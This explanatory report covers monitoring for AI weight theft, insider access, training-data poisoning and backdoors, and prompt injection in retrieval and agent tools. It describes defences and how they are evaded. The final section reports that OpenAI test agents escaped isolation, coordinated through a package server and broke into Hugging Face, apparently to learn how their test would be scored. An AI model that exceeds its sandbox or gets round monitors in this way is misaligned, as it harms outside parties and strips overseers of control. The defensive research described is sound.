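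They tested the check on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For one 30-billion-parameter model, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, which would slow a thief at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. For the service that sends 40 gigabytes a day, the same factor would turn 25 days into 5,000, or nearly 14 years. Eightfold compression would cut this to 625 days.

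The paper's abstract gives a per-token false positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its introduction gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. If a service checked all 10 billion of its daily tokens, a 1% rate would produce 100 million false alarms a day, and a 0.01% rate would produce 1 million. People couldn't review even 1 million alarms a day one by one. Rinberg and colleagues leave each provider to decide how to combine the scores.

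Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, offer a method for combining them. It examines whole answers and looks for differences where the two leading tokens were not close to a tie, because rounding rarely explains those. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

new score = old score × [1 + λ(A − q)].

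A is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 otherwise. q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200.

With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. If every other answer is suspicious, starting with the first, the score passes 200 at the thirteenth answer. The real monitor adjusts λ as it goes and averages seven scores, each with a different definition of "not close to a tie".

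With this method, an honest server has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software stay like those used to estimate q, so a software update may require a new estimate.

In tests on four models, the monitor caught every simulated thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned the 2025 scoring rule into an alarm that fires at the first token in its most suspicious category. This alarm caught none of these thieves and fired on every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using the rule this way, but the result shows that token-level alarms can perform very badly without a good way to combine them.

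Thieves who knew the seed were harder to catch. On one model, the monitor failed to catch them within 250 answers at any speed tested, up to 0.03 bits per token. At that speed, a thief who controlled all 10 billion daily tokens would steal about 38 megabytes a day, so 1 terabyte would take some 72 years. But stealing a 50-character secret key (400 bits) would take only about 13,000 tokens, or a few long answers.

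### When the stolen data is small

Volume gives little warning when the valuable data is small. The table assumes 1 kilobyte per customer record.

| Stolen data | Size | Time at 1 megabit a second | A better signal than volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 93 days | None needed |
| One day of the service's answers | 40 gigabytes | 3.7 days | Reads of the text log by an unusual account |
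| A million customer records | 1 gigabyte | 2.2 hours | Number of different customers looked up |
| An API key | 50 bytes | Less than a millisecond | Use of the key from a new address |

For customer records, counting how many customers' files someone opens is more useful than counting bytes. A claims handler at the insurer might open 40 customers' files a day, nearly all with a claim assigned to that handler. Someone who opens 400 files, or 40 with no assigned claim, stands out even though the data would fit in one email. The insurer can also add a few invented customers to the database. Nobody should look them up by name, and a letter or call to one of their addresses or phone numbers would show that the list has leaked.

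Defenders often can't detect that a thief has copied a key or password until somebody uses it. Small secrets can also leak through an AI assistant, as in the EchoLeak case, and no bandwidth cap would prevent that.

Know-how is even harder to monitor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to techniques for improving AI systems. It notes that some of these techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, neither of which would appear in a flow record.

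### Insiders with permission to read the weights

An employee who works with the weights has a valid account, a familiar computer and a good reason to read the files, so first-time alerts do not fire and decoys are unlikely to help. Monitoring has to check whether the employee did anything they did not have permission to do.

Anthropic's two-party control creates a record of approvals to compare with the storage log. An employee who needs the weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. Suppose an engineer gets two hours' access to fix a fault on one server, and the storage log shows the engineer's account copying all 200 files to a different server in that time. The approval covers the person and the time but not the copying. The second person can still approve a false reason or be part of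 the theft.

Limiting how many people have access makes this review practical. If 50 employees each make three requests a week, the company gets 7,800 requests a year. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 78 false alarms, few enough for an analyst to investigate each one properly. With 1,000 employees, it would produce 1,560. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some insisted on a few dozen people at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. RAND suggests easing the conflict with restricted software that lets people work with a model without being able to copy its weights. If someone then read the weight files directly, that alone would be suspicious.

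Anthropic's ASL-3 standard aims to stop "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access, or employees working for a foreign state. The two-party control may still deter or expose some of these people. In May 2025, the company did not claim to be secure against them and said it was working on better protection.

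A draft by Thiergart and colleagues sorts staff into five levels, with stricter background checks and closer monitoring at each successive level, and requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft also counts AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company as insider threats, but it does not yet include measures specific to them.

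An insider can also avoid the network by copying the weights to a disk and carrying it out of the building. The flow records and the bandwidth cap won't catch this, but the storage log may still record the read, and the computer's log may record that somebody connected a disk. A tight cap makes this route more attractive to thieves. If the developer ships weights between sites on disks, as the SL5 draft would require, it needs a record of every disk, who carried it and when it arrived.

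## Finding tampering in training data pipelines

A saboteur only needs to get a few small files into the company, whereas a thief has to get a large one out. If the saboteur's files reach the training data, the model learns from them, and this attack is called data poisoning. The saboteur may want to make the model perform worse or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests.

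Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator left malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

### Who can change the data at each step

Suppose the insurer trains its letter-writing model on old letters and public web pages about insurance terms. Employees label each letter by type of claim and mark the well-written ones as good examples. Different people can change the data at each step, and each change leaves a different record.

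| Step | Who can change the data | Record of the change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who can edit a source page; engineers who run the collection job | Source address, download time, hash of the file | Compare the hash with one the source has published |
| Cleaning | Engineers who can edit the cleaning code | Code version; input and output files of each job | Run the job again and compare the results |
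| Labelling | Employees and contractors who label | Labeller, time, old label and new label | Have a second person label a sample |
| Storage | Any account with write permission | Storage log | Match each write to a job; compare file hashes |
| Training | Engineers who can edit the job's settings | Job history: data version, code version, settings | Verify all the files before the job starts |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable source address and the time of download for web data, and which model wrote the text for model-generated data. Version control records much of the other information. According to *Towards Secure MLOps*, it tracks changes to data, code and training settings, and lets a team go back to an earlier version.

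The cleaning step deserves particular care because it often includes the filter that removes poisoned text. An intruder can replace this filter with a weaker one instead of altering the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples that the filter should catch. If any get through, somebody may have tampered with the filter. The team needs a list of these samples so that it can remove any the filter missed before they poison the model in training.

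### Signed manifests

A manifest is a list of the files in a dataset with a cryptographic hash for each. It protects the data between approval and training:

1. When the dataset is ready, a program calculates the hash of every file and writes the manifest.
2. An authorised person signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
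3. Before each run, the training job checks the signature, calculates the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
4. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or new, the job stops.

In this example, an intruder changes one sentence in one letter the night before training. The hashes are invented, and the table shows only their first eight characters.

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash before training | Result |
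|---|---|---|---|
| letters-01 | 7c1e90b2 | 7c1e90b2 | Same |
| letters-02 | a94f3d08 | 03bd71e6 | Changed |
| letters-03 | 5e20c7fa | 5e20c7fa | Same |

If a training file's hash doesn't match the one in the signed manifest, the training job stops, and the team searches the storage log for the account that wrote to the file. The hash doesn't show which sentence changed, so the team also needs an older copy of the file to compare. If the intruder also replaces the hash in the manifest, the manifest's signature no longer matches. This protection fails if the account that writes the data can also sign the manifest, so the private key should be stored where that account can't access it. The job should also read from a copy that nobody can edit, so that an intruder can't change a file just after the check.

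Now suppose the saboteur edited one of the public web pages a week before the insurer collected it. The collection job downloads the poisoned page, the program calculates its hash, and the authorised person signs. Every later check passes, because the file has not changed since the insurer received it.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance titled *AI Data Security*. It recommends a signed, append-only database of changes to the data, similar to the hash-chained logs that protect other records. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and each lasting change adds a new entry rather than replacing the old one. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the guidance advises the developer to abort the run and audit the whole database.

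### Web pages that change after somebody lists them

Some large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was made. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the owner of a web address can replace the picture at any time, and that anyone can buy a domain name after it expires. They calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, or in the larger COYO-700M.

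That is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M. In a test on their own computers, the researchers replaced only 1,000 of its pictures, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains to see who would request images from them. The server logs showed more than 800 dataset downloads in six months. The researchers could have poisoned these downloads, but their servers returned only an error message.

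The researchers then looked for signs that somebody had already tried the attack. A changed picture alone was poor evidence, because about 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M hosted at least one picture that had changed within months. They therefore looked for domains that had both changed pictures and a new owner. In CC3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million pictures, one domain met both conditions, but a speculator had bought it and answered every request with an advertisement. They found no sign of a real attack in either dataset.

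Hashes solve this problem if whoever compiles the list publishes one for each picture and the user's software discards any picture that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download programs checked them.

Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who required a match would lose 62% of the pictures still available, mostly because websites had resized or recompressed them. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash.

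Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when Wikipedia would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could insert false text just before then, and the copy would keep it even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected limits on editing to keep the real figure well below that. Checking the copy against a hash wouldn't reveal the false text, since it would already be in the official version.

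Waiting helps more. The researchers estimated that editors undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections before releasing it. The insurer could similarly download its web pages twice, a week apart, and review the ones that changed.

### Checking the shape of the data

Statistical checks compare a new batch of data with earlier batches, and they can catch some poison that was there from the start. The simplest are schema rules, which describe what a valid record looks like. For example, a rule might require every letter to have a date, a claim type from a fixed list and between 50 and 2,000 words. These rules mostly catch records damaged by broken software, but they also catch records planted by careless attackers.

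Another check compares the share of each category. If p is a category's share in the approved data and q is its share in the new batch, one simple distance is the largest change in any category:

d = max |q − p|.

| Type of letter | Approved data | New batch | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 46% | 45% | −1 |
| Home | 31% | 29% | −2 |
| Travel | 14% | 13% | −1 |
| Pet | 9% | 13% | +4 |

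Here d is 4 percentage points. Whether that is unusual depends on the size of the batch. With 10,000 letters, the share of pet letters would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.09 × 0.91 / 10,000) ≈ 0.3 points, so a change of 4 points needs an explanation. With 100 letters, the standard deviation is 2.9 points and the change could easily be due to chance. Even a change too large to be chance may have an innocent cause, such as a successful advertisement for pet insurance.

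The team can also run this check on sources, which may reveal more. If a website that normally supplies 40 pages suddenly supplies 290, somebody should read some of the new ones. The distance won't reveal an attacker who replaces 200 pet letters with 200 poisoned ones, because the shares stay the same.

Counting duplicates helps detect attackers who insert the same text many times to strengthen its effect. Hashing finds exact copies, and the NSA guidance also recommends looser matching to find near-copies. But ordinary duplicates are common too. For example, half the insurer's letters may end with the same paragraph about complaints.

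The guidance advises using the speed of a change to tell an attack from ordinary drift (the gradual change in real data), because slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This is reasonable for deciding what to look at first, but drift can also be abrupt. One of the guidance's own examples is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would happen overnight. An attacker can also make the change slow enough to look like drift by adding only a few documents a week.

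### Why 250 documents can escape

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger training datasets are safer from poisoning. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that they were. The paper was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

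The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so larger models got more text. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "sudo" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

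The researchers compared the model's output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, including the largest, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

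The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, their share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the 250 documents would make up 0.0000042% of the tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus holds 10 billion documents, and an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing even one of the 250. If all 250 belonged to the same category, they would raise its share of documents by 0.0000025 percentage points, far too little for any check on shares to detect. Counting documents per website could reveal them if they all came from one small site, but an attacker could put one document on each of 250 sites.

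These results weaken the case for one suggestion in the NSA guidance, published five months earlier, which is to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model forgets them. In the experiments, mixing more clean data in with the poisoned data made little difference, even in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), where the number of clean examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. Training on clean data *after* the poisoned data did slowly weaken a backdoor in some tests, so the order may matter more than the amount.

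Filters have to be very good to stop such an attack. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to plant 250 / 0.001 = 250,000 of them for 250 to survive. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token corpus, assuming 1,150 tokens per document. With the average of 1,680 that Souly and colleagues report, the share is 0.00042%. These percentages understate the filter's usefulness, because the attacker must plant a thousand times as many documents, and it is much harder to spread 250,000 pages than 250 over many websites without a jump in some site's page count.

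The study has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or insert flaws into code. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model, but this depends on having inspection methods that work.

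### Filters that read the text

One common filter uses perplexity to look for odd text. It would probably catch the random tokens in the 250-document study, but attackers can write more naturally. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test on poisoned exam questions in which the filter could flag at most 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones, while flagging examples at random would have caught about 5%. The poisoned questions were, on the whole, more fluent than the clean ones.

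Other filters have done little better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors, and a language model that judged the quality of each example, on a dataset of 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless examples. Most versions found no poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences that work on the training data. Simple filters caught a standard backdoored dataset, but none of the 11 defences reliably stopped a subtler attack.

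### Filters that watch the model's reaction

Poisoned examples may look normal to a reader and still affect the model differently from clean ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this idea to clean a set of labelled pictures:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For all the pictures with one label, record the model's internal response, a list of numbers from one of its later layers.
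3. Subtract the average response and find the direction in which the remaining differences vary most.
4. Give each picture a score, the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

In tests, 250 poisoned pictures were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time, and the method often removed all of them. But those pictures made up 5% of their label, and the condition for the method's mathematical guarantee is harder to meet when the share is smaller. The average responses to poisoned and clean examples must be at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share and σ limits how much the responses vary within each group. That gap is about 11σ at 5% and about 1,900σ at 0.00016%. The method can work without the guarantee, but there is little reason to expect it to at such a low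 share.

Activation clustering, from the same year, sorts the responses from the model's last hidden layer into two groups and looks for one that seems out of place. According to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), this works because the model recognises a real stop sign by its features but a poisoned picture partly by the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the sorting always produces two groups, even from clean data, so someone still has to decide whether the split is a sign of poisoning. Subtle triggers also defeat both methods. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned pictures in most tests, although 100 of the 800 pictures were poisoned.

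A newer method scores each example separately instead of comparing examples with one another. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate the gradient for each example, meaning the changes that training on it would make to the model's weights. They expected a clean example to push the weights mainly in a few directions, and a poisoned one to spread its effect over more, because it has to teach both the normal task and the response to the trigger. To measure the spread, they take the strengths of the k strongest directions, divide each by their total to get shares pⱼ, and calculate

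H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln k.

With two directions, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give H ≈ 0.47, while equal shares give H = 1. The real method uses 16 directions and flags examples with a high H.

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, but it also flagged many clean ones. On one question-and-answer dataset, its scores imply a precision of 54% to 58%. At that precision, if 100 of 1,000 examples were poisoned, it would also flag about 80 of the 900 clean ones. A developer fine-tuning a model can tolerate losing those. The method is also fast, taking 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

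However, the filter has not solved the problem of the 250 documents. Zhao and colleagues tested it on fine-tuning data in which at least 1% of the examples were poisoned, which is at least 400,000 times the share in the 10-billion-document corpus. If the filter wrongly flagged 9% of that corpus, it would discard 900 million clean documents, too many for anyone to review to find the attack.

### Labels, code and user feedback

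Since filters miss so much, it matters who could have changed the data. Labels are an easy target because changing them leaves the text the same. Suppose a second employee checks 100 letters from each labeller and normally disagrees with four of the labels, but disagrees with 11 of one labeller's. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 2, so this is 3.6 standard deviations above average. The labeller may be new or careless, but the team should look at the letters.

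A saboteur can avoid that check by mislabelling only one kind of letter. For example, they could always mark letters that recommend a certain repair garage as good examples and label everything else honestly. The sample of 100 may then contain only one such letter or none. To catch this, the team would need to record the labeller's name with every label and compare labellers' decisions on the same kind of letter.

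Changes to the pipeline's code need similar records. A single line in the cleaning job can delete every letter that mentions a complaint, and the resulting files will have valid hashes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring at least two people to approve changes to datasets and filters, and keeping a log that nobody can alter. They also suggest dividing the filters among separate teams so that no insider knows all of them, but admit that this slows the work and may lead to worse filters.

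User feedback is easy to forget because it arrives after the model is in use. If the insurer trains the model on claims handlers' ratings of its drafts, those ratings are training data. The NSA guidance therefore asks for the same security standards for user feedback as for other training data. Suppose 100 handlers each rate 20 drafts a week. An attacker who took over five accounts and rated 200 drafts from each would supply 1,000 of that week's 2,900 ratings, or 34%. A weekly limit of 30 ratings per account would cut that to 150 of 2,050, or 7%. The insurer could also keep each week's ratings out of training until somebody has checked for accounts with a sudden rise in ratings and for groups of accounts that always rate the same drafts the same way.

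### Signed models and models from elsewhere

After training, an intruder can replace the model file instead of tampering with the data. As with the dataset, the developer signs a hash of the approved weights, and the server checks the file against that hash before loading it. Banerjee and Aarne advise repeating the check regularly while the model is in use, and keeping signed records of the versions saved during training, including each version's data sources, settings and test results.

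During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them against. Saving the weights at every step would give investigators a full history, but for a 1-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, that would require 100,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that storage would be a major bottleneck and call for more research.

A valid signature shows that the file is the one the developer approved. If the training data contained a backdoor, the approved file contains it too. This is a particular problem for a company that downloads another developer's model and has no access to the training data. The NSA guidance suggests asking the supplier to certify that the data contained no *known* compromised material, but this does little to protect against poisoned data that the supplier missed.

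The company can also examine the model itself. Microsoft built a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and searches them for possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary with the context.

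Searching a model's unprompted output for traces of poisoned training data works only if the model repeats the poison, which not every model does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. Their method, which compares internal responses between models, made that text stand out. The text revealed the subject of the trigger but not the trigger itself, because it mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone.

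*ToxScreen* (2026) provides a set of poisoned models for comparing such methods. Some of these models also scored unusually low or high on truthfulness tests and were easier to jailbreak. An auditor who lacks the training data and doesn't know what the trigger might be could start by checking for these side effects.

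## Watching the documents a model reads and the tools it calls

A model with clean training data can still come across hostile text while it works. The insurer's claims assistant, for example, looks up the customer's policy before it drafts a letter. Engineers call this lookup retrieval, and it usually goes like this:

1. A program splits the company's documents into passages and calculates an embedding for each.
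2. When a question arrives, the program calculates an embedding for the question too.
3. It selects the few passages whose embeddings lie closest to the question's.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

By the fourth step, the handler's question, the company's standing instructions and the retrieved passages form one stretch of text. The model can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest, so a sentence in a passage can act as an instruction. The risk is greater with agents, because they also read emails, web pages and the results of their tool calls, and can act on what they read.

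### How few documents it takes

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can make a model give a false answer by planting a few passages in the database it reads from. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the method described above.) The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes passages similar enough to the question for the program to retrieve them and persuasive enough for the model to repeat the false answer. Planting five passages per question in databases of millions produced the false answer about 90% of the time.

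Five planted passages make up 0.0002% of a database of 2.5 million. Their small share hardly matters, because the model receives only the few passages closest to the question, and all of those can be planted ones. A check on the overall make-up of the database would miss them, as it would miss 250 poisoned documents in a training set.

The attack would also show up in the store's write log, which shows which account added the passages, and in the retrieval records, which show which passages they displaced. A team could raise an alert when passages less than a week old replace older ones in most of the top results for a question. The alert will also fire when the insurer rewrites its flood cover, but somebody at the company will know about that change.

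An attacker who cannot write to the store may get an agent to do it. Many agents keep a memory, a set of notes from earlier tasks. Suppose an attacker uses an email to get the claims assistant to save a note that a certain garage is an approved repairer. Deleting the email does not remove the note, which can influence letters about car repairs for months. The records of those later letters show only that the assistant consulted its own memory. Each note should therefore carry the ID of the task that wrote it, so an analyst can trace a bad letter to the note and the note to the email.

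### What a useful trace holds

A trace is the set of records for one task, linked by a shared ID. Each record, called a span, covers one step, such as a model call, a document lookup or a tool call. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report on their own operation, is developing common field names for generative AI. The table compares what an investigator needs with the fields in an older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from before the project moved this work elsewhere.

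| What to record | Field in the conventions | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | Yes, opt-in, with a relevance score | Which text influenced the answer |
| Document version and last editor | None listed | Whether somebody changed the text shortly before |
| Tool name | Yes, recommended | What kind of action the agent took |
| Tool arguments and result | Yes, opt-in | Which file it opened, or what it sent |
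| Identity behind the action | The agent's name and version, but not the person | Whose permissions the agent used |
| Destination of any output | No separate field for tools; often in the arguments | Where the data went |

The software doesn't record an opt-in field until somebody switches it on. A default trace might therefore show that the assistant called `send_email`, but not whom it wrote to. OpenTelemetry warns that these fields may contain sensitive information, which is a good reason for caution about recording the full text. The insurer could still record document IDs and destinations, which reveal much less than the contents of a claim.

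An analyst can look up the document ID in the store's history to find the version and the last editor. This works only if the store keeps old versions. Otherwise an attacker can edit a document, wait for the assistant to read it and then restore the original wording.

The field names may still change. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on August 21 the conventions still had the status "Development" and no official release. They now also cover memory operations. OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing software to keep the older field names as the default, so one company's logs can easily contain two sets of names, and a detection rule that searches for only one set will miss records that use the other.

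### An email, a file and an unfamiliar address

In this invented trace, a claims handler has asked the assistant to summarise the morning's messages.

| Time | Step | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Receives the request | Handler 27: summarise this morning's messages |
| 09:14:05 | Reads an email | Message 8812, from outside the company |
| 09:14:11 | Opens an internal file | List of recent payouts, version 14, last edited by the finance team |
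| 09:14:16 | Contacts a web address | No earlier contact on record; 6 kilobytes sent |

The assistant reads outside emails all day. It opens the payout list whenever a handler asks about a payment, and it contacts a new address whenever a customer chooses a garage the insurer has not used before. An alert on any one of these steps would be useless, but all three in that order are worrying, because the assistant has read a stranger's text and then sent private data to an unfamiliar address.

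A rule can detect the combination by marking the task as it goes along:

1. When the assistant reads text from outside the company, mark the task "exposed".
2. When it opens an internal file, mark the task "private".
3. If a task with both marks contacts an address that is not on the known list, raise an alert.

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 tasks a day. In 40% of them it reads outside text, in 50% it opens an internal file, and in 2% it contacts a new address. Separate alerts would fire 4,000, 5,000 and 200 times. If the steps were independent, all three would occur in

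10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 40 tasks.

If the steps also came in random order, the new address would come last in a third of those, or about 13. Real steps are not independent, because an email about a claim is a good reason to open the claim. The insurer would therefore have to count the matches in its own logs.

Some of the 13 will be harmless. For example, a garage may email an estimate, and the assistant may then open the claim and upload an approval to the garage's website. The handler's request helps distinguish these cases from attacks. Approving a repair involves contacting the garage, but summarising the morning's messages does not involve the payout list or an outgoing message. The rule also misses attacks whose steps are split across tasks. A note in the assistant's memory can carry the hostile instruction from Monday's task to Thursday's, so a task that reads such a note should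 inherit the "exposed" mark.

### Data that leaves inside an answer

This rule would have missed the EchoLeak flaw of 2025, in which one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot give away private data. Copilot wrote an answer containing an image address with the stolen data in it, and the victim's browser fetched the image automatically, so Copilot did not need a tool to send the data. The request went through a Microsoft service that the browser already trusted, so the first address it contacted was familiar.

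A log of tool calls would have shown no data leaving. The retrieval record would have included the hostile email, but it would also have included harmless outside emails. The text of the answer would have been better evidence, because it contained a long web address that nobody had asked for. A monitor could treat every link in an answer as an outgoing message and compare it with the files the assistant had just read. Encoding the data would defeat a simple comparison, but the link would still be unusually long.

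### Detectors that look for hostile text

Other detectors look for the hostile text itself or its effect on the model. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's internal activity while it answers to distinguish answers based on poisoned passages from normal ones. The detector caught 98% of the poisoned answers, with a false positive rate of about 1%. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model through an API do not have.

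Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, used a second language model to find and remove hidden instructions before the agent read the text. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, both the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed were below 1%. Even a false positive rate of 1% of documents would mean 1,000 false alarms a day for an assistant that reads 100,000 harmless documents daily.

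Such figures also tend to fall once attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including several detectors, against attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the tailored attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction, but stolen data still has to be sent somewhere, so a company with a good text filter should still keep records of the model's actions.

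### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a server that OpenAI used to supply software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

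OpenAI's monitoring had produced warnings well before the break-in. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes these alerts:

| Date | What the alert concerned | Evidence behind it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A scan of the internal research network | Alert from a security monitoring tool | Staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | Failure of the package server | Monitoring alert, then unauthorised users and settings on the server | Staff rebuilt the server; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
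| July 19 | Unusual identity-related API calls by the package server's accounts | Alert from the security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The detector raised its first alert two weeks before the agents obtained data from Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The staff who investigated the alert found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. But OpenAI says the significance of the messages was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response.

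Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts through the company's security records. The company noticed the intrusion by linking several signals, none of which exposed it alone. The disclosure does not give the time of the first alert, but it was published on Thursday, July 16, and dates the detection to "earlier this week". The agents had got their first data early on the previous Saturday, so detection probably took about two days or more. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed the response.

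Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. A later timeline from Hugging Face, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, counts about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face reconstructed them from the attacking agents' own logs on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), which a more careful intruder might not have left behind.

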